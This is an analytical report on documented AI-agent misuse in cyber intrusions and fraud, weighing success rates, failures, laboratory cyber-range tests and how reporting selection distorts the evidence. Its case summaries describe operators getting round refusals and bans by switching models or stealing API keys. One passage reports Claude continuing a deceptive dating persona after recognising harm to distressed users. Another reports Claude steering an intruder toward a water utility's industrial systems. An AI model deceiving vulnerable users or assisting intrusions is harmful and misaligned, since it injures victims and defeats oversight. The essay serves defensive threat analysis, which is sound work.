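The campaign Mandiant investigated, in which agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, involved similar preparation. The attacker used one prompt, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the scanning and harvesting followed playbooks written in advance. The agents worked from inside cloud systems the attacker had already compromised, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses and defenders were less likely to block it. The six hours don't include the time taken for that first break-in. The number of stolen credentials doesn't show how often the intrusions succeeded, because one badly protected server can hold hundreds of them.

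OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server on which an attacker had used Claude Code and Codex. The attacker often gave vague prompts that showed little skill, and Claude filled the gaps by researching exposed services, looking for flaws, writing exploit code and checking that the access worked. The attacker breached 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The operators in the Cairn cases may have known much more than their one-line goals suggest, but this attacker apparently knew little, so the models must have supplied most of the expertise.

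### GTG-50029 and the other success rates

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 (33 percent) of the 42 organisations that Anthropic lists as tracked targets. Anthropic places this case and GTG-50014 among its most autonomous cases.

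The damage is better documented than in the campaign against online shops. The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them children. The agents extracted about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined some of this with data from older breaches and published a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

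It is tempting to conclude that GTG-50029's agents were four times as good as the ones that attacked the shops, since 33 percent is four times 8 percent. The rates from the four campaigns with usable counts vary even more than that:

| Campaign | Attempted | Succeeded | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, observed by NorForge | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 | About 8 percent | The agents reached their goal, running code on the site |
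| Online retailers, investigated by Gambit | Up to 100 companies | At least 27 | At least 27 percent | The operator compromised the company |
| GTG-50029 | 42 tracked organisations | At least 14 | At least 33 percent | Internal access |
| CL-STA-1238, investigated by Unit 42 | At least 19 organisations | 10 | At most 53 percent | Unauthorised access or removal of data |

Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives the upper limit of 100 companies in Gambit's case. That figure may not cover exactly the same period as the 27 successes.

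One reason for the gap is that NorForge's campaign is counted in websites and the others in organisations. An organisation may have several websites, and the attacker needs to get into only one. Suppose the agents have an 8 percent chance of getting into each site, independently of the others, and each organisation has five sites. The chance of getting into at least one is then 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34 percent, which is about the same as GTG-50029's rate even though the agents' ability hasn't changed. Real sites aren't independent, because the same careless administrator may look after all five, but the unit of counting clearly makes a large difference.

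The attackers also spent very different amounts of effort on each target. GTG-50029's campaign targeted 42 organisations over a month, while the other hacker went through 1,200 sites in three weeks. When targets resisted DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, the CL-STA-1238 operators tried again with the more capable V4 Pro. Unit 42 counted 25 operations against the 19 or more organisations, so the success rate per operation would be lower than the rate per organisation.

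At least four of GTG-50029's successes used the same exploit. The hacktivist developed it with Claude for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, and tested it in a small laboratory set-up in the same session. Finding the flaw took real skill, but reusing the exploit took much less, and it worked only against sites running WordPress.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the hacktivist attacked all 42 "tracked" organisations or only listed some of them. If the agents tried to enter only 28, for example, their success rate would be at least 50 percent. Claude may also have refused some of GTG-50029's requests, whereas neither of the developers' models in the CL-STA-1238 case refused. The failures in that case are therefore somewhat better evidence of a limit on the agents' ability.

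None of the four rates comes from a random sample of organisations, and in three of them the attackers or the investigators may have dropped targets that looked hopeless. NorForge's rate is probably the best guide to how often an agent succeeds with little help, because it is based on many attempts and the panels listed failures as well as successes. But it covers only online shops, a cheap model and a fairly modest kind of success.

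### The attacks on PaperCut

A report can also give a high number of targets without a success rate. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage their printers. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* summarises Google's account of what followed. Within a day, researchers had used AI to produce working exploits. Four days later, an attacker launched exploits against hundreds of organisations.

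Google's analysts believe this attacker "probably" used AI, but they don't know whether an agent ran the attacks. A person could have used a model to write the exploit and then launched it with an ordinary script. The "hundreds" of organisations are those attacked, and far fewer may have been breached. The case shows how quickly a publicly known flaw can become a mass attack, but it adds little to an estimate of what an agent can do by itself.

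NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* gives Google's explanation of why models should be useful for attacking flaws that already have a patch. The attacker can concentrate on a small set of sources, such as the code before and after the change, the release notes and other people's research, instead of examining a whole program for an unknown flaw. But models also produce many exploits that don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check them one by one.

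### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Fagerland told Reuters that the campaign against online shops showed agents carrying out complex intrusions "from start to finish without human intervention". He had assumed agents would need at least some supervision. But Google's threat-intelligence group had written in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

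The dates explain part of this. Google published its statement on 8 September, more than two weeks before the campaign against online shops began and on the day Amazon gives for the start of the attacks on universities. Some of the CL-STA-1238 operations took place in August, but Unit 42 didn't describe them publicly until November. Google had reported only what it had seen, and added that attackers could be moving in that direction.

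By 16 November, Google's analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It connected several agents to commercial and locally run models. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identified what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. Google described this as the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google's September report, which predated this discovery, had described only partly automated sequences of scanning and exploitation.

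It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held stolen data, but other attack scripts on it, including some for guessing passwords, may have obtained that data. A comment in one configuration file called the system a "pilot". Exploits launched without a human can still fail, and Google has not said how many break-ins succeeded.

Google still didn't describe this as a fully autonomous attack. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished the cases it had observed from attacks that run autonomously through every stage of an intrusion. Google predicted that attacks with almost no human involvement would appear within one to three months. A less careful claim on its company blog was that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. By then, Google had also observed attackers using Cairn against targets that included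 the American aerospace sector.

The remaining difference between NorForge and Google in November was mostly in how they defined autonomy. NorForge counts only the steps from when an agent has a target and a goal to when it has a foothold on the website. By that standard, many of the attacks on online shops were autonomous. Google's phrase "every stage" presumably also includes later steps, such as moving to further systems and removing data. Nobody has shown that the agents took those steps at the shops, so the campaign wouldn't meet Google's definition.

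It is also unclear how much the hacker helped the agents. Cairn's control panels let an operator redirect agents and add information during an attack, and an operator did so in the Amazon case. Fagerland began finding the panels around 2 October, so he could watch the later attacks live but would have had to rely on saved records for the first week. If the hacker had helped with a few of the harder break-ins, the 8 percent would slightly overstate what the agents could do alone. It would take a great many interventions to change the overall picture, though, and one hacker couldn't have closely supervised more than 1,100 projects in three weeks.

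## Fraud carried out with AI agents

During a break-in, an agent usually finds out within seconds whether a command has worked. Fraud gives much slower and vaguer feedback. A fraudster has to keep up a false identity, remember every lie told and win somebody's trust over days or weeks. If a victim stops replying, she may be suspicious or just busy, and it is hard to know whether another message would help. An agent could therefore be good at breaking into servers but poor at fraud, or the other way round.

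A model can have three roles in a fraud. It may write material for a person to use, such as a false CV, a message or the ransom notes Claude wrote for GTG-2002. It may talk to victims directly, without a person choosing each reply. Or it may run the operation as an agent, deciding whom to approach, when to ask for money and what to do if the victim hesitates.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea earns money by placing people in remote programming jobs abroad under false identities. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes workers who used Claude both to get these jobs and to do them. Claude invented career histories, tailored CVs and cover letters to specific job advertisements, prepared interview answers and helped during coding tests. Once the workers were hired, it wrote and corrected their code, helped them answer reviewers' comments and drafted messages to colleagues.

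Most of this activity was ordinary programming:

| Activity | Share of use |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites that visitors see | 61 percent |
| General programming | 26 percent |
| Preparing for interviews | 10 percent |
| Programming for servers | 3 percent |

Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with people who already had jobs. Programming made up 90 percent of the use, so the workers may have done some of the programming for tests and portfolios.

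According to Anthropic, the workers apparently couldn't write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. They needed step-by-step guidance even for basic parts of a web page. Prompts are imperfect evidence of what someone can't do, because good programmers also give models tasks they could do themselves. But Anthropic's simulated examples include a question about how to check whether a programming language was installed, which a working software engineer would rarely need to ask.

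Anthropic argues that AI removed a bottleneck, since North Korea previously had to train its fake remote workers for years. But the scheme began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026) cites Justice Department data that fake workers got into more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2024 and earned at least $6.8 million for North Korea. AI has therefore probably let less skilled people join an existing scheme. Anthropic also cites FBI assessments that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but nobody has published how much of either sum depended on AI.

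The case is weak evidence that a model can deceive people by itself. Employers who hire these workers get real code, which Claude also writes for honest customers. PYMNTS reports that an adviser at Google's threat-intelligence group recalled telling a client that one of its workers was a North Korean operative. The client asked if the adviser was sure, because the man was "one of our best employees". But the adviser didn't say how much this worker relied on AI. Anthropic's statement that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies is based on public reporting, not its own logs.

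Later accounts describe workers using AI in the interviews themselves, with a good deal of human help. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes workers who got answers from transcription software and chatbots, and who often repeated ChatGPT's words verbatim. At least two other people looked after the laptops that employers had sent. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell with a similar arrangement. In a laptop farm, someone keeps employers' laptops running so that workers can log in from abroad.

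Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*, citing the Financial Times, reports that when companies tightened their hiring checks, the North Koreans began paying real people to do the interviews. Once hired, the North Koreans used chatbots to do the work, sometimes for several jobs at once.

The scheme has also grown more organised. ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* reports that one group used at least 22 invented personas and sent up to 60 applications a day, and that a separate group got at least five jobs this year. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the scheme has spread from technology into healthcare, sales and marketing. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* mentions timesheets for tracking applications and slide decks with advice on getting hired, so people seem to manage the work closely.

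All this shows that models write material for the scheme. A worker who reads ChatGPT's answers aloud almost lets the model hold the conversation, but a person still faces the interviewer and decides what to repeat. There is no good evidence that an agent runs any of these operations. JD Supra's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* summarises a report that found two such groups, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, only "toying with" agents.

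### A network of dating apps

The best evidence of a model conversing with victims comes from a case Anthropic labels GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people.

The personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or about 169,000 a day. A person who wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people to write as many.

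It is less clear how well Claude maintained a relationship. The messages average about 94 for each of the 25,000 users, which could mean one conversation that lasted two weeks or ten that ended after about nine messages each. Anthropic has not published how long users typically stayed with one persona. Claude also had a lot of help. The studio instructed it to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages with each persona, never admit that it was automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

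People did the tasks that Claude couldn't. About one in four profiles belonged to a gig worker, whom the studio paid for messages, live video calls and follows on social media. A user who had spoken to one real match on video would presumably be less suspicious of the others. The gig workers also had a model, from another developer, that suggested three replies to choose from.

Users had a quota of messages and matches, and bought coins to get more. Claude therefore made money for the studio by keeping people talking, which is surely much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent or how many of them saw through the personas.

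The case is also weak evidence about Claude's disposition. Anthropic explains that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that Claude couldn't see the payments or the deception from inside any exchange. But Claude could see the instruction never to admit to being automated. In a few sampled exchanges, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

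Claude wrote software for this operation and talked to its victims. But the studio decided how the apps would make money, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an agent ran the business.

### Scam operations in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a smaller operation that also let a model talk to victims. "Date Bait" was a fake dating agency that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Men who clicked on its advertisements reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered them a menu of women and relationships. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies.

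After the receptionist had built some trust, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victim to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. The scammers called the final payment the "kill". They calculated the amount themselves, although ChatGPT included it in their daily reports.

So the model handled the conversation in the easier part of the fraud, and people took over when it was time to ask for large sums. OpenAI also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason victims engaged, so the chatbot may only partly explain why they did.

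OpenAI estimated that the Date Bait scammers were probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Their messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, though it was closer to $1,200 at the early 2026 exchange rate. The letter is not evidence that the victim paid.

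Other Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT mainly to write and translate. In one operation, which OpenAI calls "False Witness", they posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. The FBI has also published a warning about this scam, so OpenAI is not the only source for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. In both operations the scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses either.

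The Poipet network was also advertising for "chatters", with flights and meals included. It may have recruited people to talk to victims because the models weren't good enough. Cost is another possible reason, since some of the network's messages referred to staff debts and apparent detention, and a model saves little money compared with people who can't leave. The scammers may also have been slow to change. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that the criminals and state groups OpenAI banned were repeatedly building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI.

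### Tools for other fraudsters

Some criminals used Claude to make tools for other fraudsters. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and wrote messages for romance scammers. The bot advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. Each scammer still decided what to send. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain a service that checked and resold stolen payment cards. Anthropic also mentioned a service that sold synthetic identities, but its description of that service repeats the text about the card service, so Claude's role is unclear.

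Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a "fraud account factory" run by GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms. GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. The system passed the identity checks automatically and stored the accounts for later use. Of all the cases, this comes closest to a fraud that ran by itself, but an ordinary script can also fill in forms. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude made any of the decisions, how many accounts were opened, or how much money was lost.

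### Weaker evidence than the intrusions

| Case | Role that the evidence establishes | What people did | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean workers | Writing, including code | Sat interviews, kept laptops, managed the scheme | At least $6.8 million in earnings from 2020 to 2024; none traced to a model |
| Dating apps | Conversing | Made video calls, followed users on social media, designed the business | None reported |
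| Date Bait | Conversing at first, then writing | Pressed victims for money | Not verified |
| False Witness and the Poipet network | Writing and translating | Dealt with victims and collected payments | Not verified |
| GTG-50020's account factory | None clearly | Set up the system | None reported |

None of these cases shows that an agent ran a fraud, whereas several of the intrusions show agents choosing methods, acting on the results and getting into real systems. The difference is partly in what investigators can observe. In the Mexican case, Gambit could compare a command with what happened on the server. An AI developer can read a message to a fraud victim, but usually can't tell whether the victim believed it or paid. Much of what the developer sees is text that a model wrote for a scheme built by people, and even excellent text might have made no difference to the result.

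An experiment provides better evidence that an agent can win somebody's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants talked to a human or an agent over seven days, in conversations modelled on romance scams. They trusted the agent more (p = 0.007; a gap at least this large would arise in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments if they trusted both equally). When their partner asked them to do something, 46 percent complied with the agent and 18 percent with the human.

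That difference is large, so the scammers' use of human chatters is not good evidence that models can't persuade. But a volunteer who does a task for a study risks much less than a victim who sends money to a stranger. The experiment also tested only the conversation, not whether an agent could find its own victims, collect their payments and keep the fraud going.

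## Attempts that failed

Failed break-ins are easier to recognise than failed frauds. In three intrusion cases, the operator clearly wanted something and never got it. These cases can help show the limits of an agent's ability, but only if those limits caused the failure, because some obstacles would stop a much better agent too.

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, the operator behind the breach of Mexican government agencies got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the operator then told Claude to survey the internal network, and that Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Staff can use vNode's web page to monitor and control industrial systems.

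The operator hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude still identified the server's purpose and rated it valuable because it might lead to the equipment that runs the utility. It also recommended the server as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos says Claude identified the server within hours of the break-in, and that a person working by hand would usually need much longer.

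Noticing a link between an office network and industrial equipment is partly a skill that agents show in ordinary work. If the utility's own IT staff had asked Claude for an inventory of their network, they would have wanted it to point out such a link. But the skill matters more when an attacker is using the agent. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial ones, so an agent that notices the link could lead many of them to targets they would otherwise have missed.

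The web page required only a password, so Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing. None of the guesses worked. The operator went back to stealing data from other systems, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the industrial equipment.

The immediate reason for the failure was that the right password wasn't on Claude's lists. We can learn little about Claude's skill from this, because an ordinary script can guess passwords and the result depends mostly on the password. We also don't know whether Claude could have done anything harmful with the equipment if it had got through. Dragos thinks current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure.

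The operator may also have given up early. In Amazon's university case, the agents spent about 22 hours on two approaches that failed before they found a way in. Nobody seems to have asked Claude to keep trying like that in Monterrey, so we can't tell whether a third or fourth approach would have worked.

Claude's tools were good enough to steal data from several office systems at once, but they didn't help with an unknown password. Claude had written a program of about 17,000 lines for work inside the victims' networks, probably the same one that sent server data to GPT-4.1, and repaired it when something failed. It also developed a separate system for controlling compromised machines from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of such programming to hours.

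Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that utilities now need such monitoring because preventive measures such as firewalls and password changes are no longer enough. In this case, a password kept the attacker out of the industrial network without monitoring, although the attacker had already done serious damage on the office side.

### The FortiGate campaign

A second operator was far more successful at breaking in but often failed soon afterwards. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group. The operator compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS found the operator's plans, tools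 and victim data on a publicly accessible server.

The operator got into the firewalls through management pages that their owners had left open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Once inside a firewall, the operator copied its settings, which contained recoverable passwords and a description of the network behind it. At several organisations, this was enough to take over the system that manages user accounts and copy its complete database of credentials. The operator also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before they encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom.

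The attacks usually failed when they required anything more than the simplest automated methods. According to the operator's own notes, the victim had already patched the software, the necessary connection was closed, or the flaw didn't affect the version in use. In one case the operator got into the victim's network, but the final assessment was that the important systems were "well-protected". When blocked, the operator generally moved on to an easier victim.

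This makes sense for a criminal with hundreds of victims to choose from. It also means the failures don't show how well the models would have done with more time on one network.

The operator's lack of skill probably explains many of the failures. According to AWS, the models produced technically accurate commands, but the operator couldn't adapt when the victim's system differed from the plan or work out why an exploit had failed. In one case, the operator gave a model a full description of a victim's internal network, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach other systems.

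Cairn works quite differently. If a person carries out a model's plan and doesn't understand an error message, the attempt ends, whereas an agent sees the error and can try again. Some of the failed FortiGate attempts might have succeeded if the same models had received the results directly.

We can't tell how much of the work the operator did this way. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names DeepSeek and Claude as two of the models and reports that the server held a Claude settings file with pre-approved permissions. Such a file is mainly useful if Claude is running commands, so part of the campaign may have used an agent.

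The models also made mistakes. AWS found that the reconnaissance tool, which a model had helped write, worked for the operator's main purpose but broke in unusual situations. Too much of the work on its code had gone into formatting, at the expense of function. A skilled programmer could have fixed these problems, but this operator apparently couldn't.

CyberInsider also reports 2,516 targets in 106 countries. This count and the 600 compromised firewalls come from different steps of the campaign. The program that produced the larger count started from firewall settings the operator had already obtained, and then tried to get into the networks behind them. Dividing 600 by 2,516 therefore doesn't give a success rate.

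### GTG-50020 and the unreleased Claude model

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal behind the account factory, was more capable. Anthropic reports that the operator stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The operator then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into exposing its credentials, including keys for several companies' models.

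Another campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The operator had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes for each company. The operator wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

Anthropic says that nobody reached the model, but not how many of the thirty companies the operator broke into, so some of the break-ins may have succeeded. Most AI companies have no access to another developer's unreleased model, so an operator with a perfect agent could have broken into all thirty and still not found a way to use it.

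Anthropic also doesn't say what the dozen or more routes were or what blocked them. It says the operator never compromised Anthropic's own systems, but that could mean Anthropic repelled direct attacks or that the operator only tried to get in through other companies. Anthropic has an interest in saying its unreleased models are secure, though it is also best placed to know whether someone used one.

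The operator had a good harness, so poor equipment probably doesn't explain the failure. In one workflow, a person defined the target, several agents searched it for weaknesses and tried to exploit them, and the system then checked whether the resulting access worked. Another workflow attacked web applications without human supervision. The case shows that such a harness can repeat an attack on many companies very quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents can break into the one place where a valuable secret is kept.

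### Causes of failure

The evidence for each possible cause varies a good deal between the cases.

| Possible cause | Monterrey | FortiGate campaign | GTG-50020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Yes, a password that Claude didn't guess | Yes, patched software and closed connections | Likely, but Anthropic gives no details |
| Missing skill in the operator | Possibly, since the operator gave up after two rounds | Yes | Unlikely |
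| Errors by the model | No clear sign | Yes, fragile tools | Unknown |
| Refusal | No, Claude carried out the attempt | AWS doesn't mention it | Unknown |
| Account bans | No sign that a ban ended the attempt | No sign that a ban ended the attacks | Possible, but the timing is unknown |

**Errors by the model.** Laboratory tests show more clearly than real attacks how quickly this cause of failure is disappearing, because they can exclude defenders and unskilled operators. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks. The attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in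 three of ten attempts.

Another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial systems, as Monterrey did. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result didn't show whether it could handle the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. An agent's failure in January 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a later one would fail at the same task. Neither network was defended, though, and the agent already had access at the start.

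An operator's lack of skill probably no longer explains why attempts fail, since the apparently unskilled attacker in the OALABS case breached 14 companies with the help of agents. The operator's judgement may still matter in deciding whether a target is worth another day's work, as in Monterrey.

Whether a better agent could get past a strong defence depends on the defence. A random password of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible values. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than a trillion years, so guessing is impractical however skilled the agent is. But a better agent might look for a copy of the password on somebody's computer, or for a flaw that lets it in without the password.

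Patches offer less lasting protection. They stopped the FortiGate operator, who relied on publicly known flaws, but they wouldn't have stopped the Cairn agents in Amazon's university case, because those agents used an unreported flaw. Patching still protects against the many attackers who don't know of any unreported flaws, and it forces the others to do more work.

The most important recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a harder AISI test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has three separate systems for managing accounts, protected connections and security software on its machines, and AISI didn't plant a route through it. The agents were given a connection to the network but no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's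 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The FortiGate operator couldn't do this when an attack plan failed.

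Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside, so the test is weaker evidence about the first stage of an intrusion. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve them.

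Zero Energy had no human defenders either. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A team that notices thousands of password guesses can disconnect the machine they come from before the agent tries something else. But an agent that has already found a valid login may not need to do anything so conspicuous.

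Taking a system off the internet, which Haigh also recommends where possible, is probably more dependable. The FortiGate operator would then have had no management page to attack from outside. A more capable agent would have the same problem unless it got in through another machine.

When a refusal or an account ban stops an attempt, the failure doesn't show a limit on what the agent could do. A refusal can stop a capable agent as well as a weak one, but only while the safeguards hold and the operator has no other model to use. Claude's refusals didn't prevent the wider Mexican breach.

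If an operator depends on a single account, banning that account is as effective when the model is strong as when it is weak. But GTG-50020 switched automatically to a victim's keys, so closing one account might have interrupted it only briefly. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report, but doesn't say whether that disruption ended GTG-50020's search.

Operators can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where no provider can ban them. In 2025 tests, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability. It later found a smaller gap but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

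## How reliable and how typical the reported cases are

All the cases so far, including the failures, became known because somebody noticed them and thought them worth publishing. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. Choosing cases this way is sensible for warning defenders, but it gives a distorted picture of how agents usually perform.

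Selecting striking cases distorts estimates of how often agents succeed much more than estimates of what they can do at their best. Suppose 1,000 operators each direct the same agent at a different company, and the agent breaks into 20. If the developer publishes the five most alarming break-ins, a reader might think the agent nearly always succeeds, although its success rate is 2 percent. But those five cases are still good evidence that the agent can break into a company.

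### Operations that nobody reports

The best agents may be more capable than the reported cases suggest, because some operations go undetected. Several of the known operators were careless and left control panels or file servers open to the internet. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no logs with a developer, and perhaps no files for anyone to find. If careful operators also tend to be skilled, the missing operations include some of the most capable ones. Many failures are missing too, because hardly anyone publishes a report about an agent that scanned a website and got no further. Including all the missing operations could therefore raise or lower the average result, but could only raise the best result or leave it unchanged.

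A lot of misuse probably never appears in developers' reports. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to cyberattacks, worked with foreign security firms and found around 1,000 suspected attack servers that had been online since October 2026. Most hosted platforms such as Artex, a Chinese tool for automated security testing, and one contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic. We can't infer from the number of servers how many break-ins succeeded.

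Agents seem to have been much rarer a year earlier. By December 2025, the decoy run by Palisade Research had recorded 16.6 million interactions. Of these, 14 looked like the work of AI agents, and three of those, or about one in every 5.5 million interactions, passed a second test. The share of attackers that were agents could be different, because a simple scanning program can contact a decoy thousands of times, and the count leaves out any agent that ignored the planted text. The 14 interactions came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

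Account bans also distort the evidence by cutting campaigns short. An operator whom Anthropic bans after a week might have broken into more organisations in the second week, so the published results understate what the agent could have achieved. The effect is smaller when the operator has another way to reach a model. For example, GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

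### The study of 832 accounts

The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are the nearest thing to a population of cases. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarized the activity of each account and matched the techniques in it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

Even this isn't a random sample of misuse. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excluded people who asked two questions about malware and never returned. It therefore probably overstates how serious the average banned account's misuse was. It also can't include people Anthropic didn't catch.

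Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or hide them:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84.4 percent |
| Developing attack tools and other capabilities | 69 percent |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9 percent |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5 percent |
| Using remote-access services to do so | Under 1.5 percent |

The figure for collecting data looks high compared with the figure for moving between machines. This may be because many operators asked for programs that collect files from a victim's computer, which Claude can write without being inside the network.

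Guru and colleagues don't count orchestrated attacks, in which an agent links several stages, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, and the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for them. But so few accounts used Claude to move between machines that at most 6.5 percent of accounts, and probably far fewer, can have been involved in attacks that reached as deep into a victim's network as GTG-1002's. One group may also have held several accounts.

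In Anthropic's September 2026 report, by contrast, AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the cyber operations. The gap between a majority and a few percent suggests how strongly the results depend on which cases are chosen. Part of the gap may reflect a real change over time, since most of the cases in the September report are later.

The study also contains some evidence of change. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share would rise if Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, even if the attackers did nothing new.

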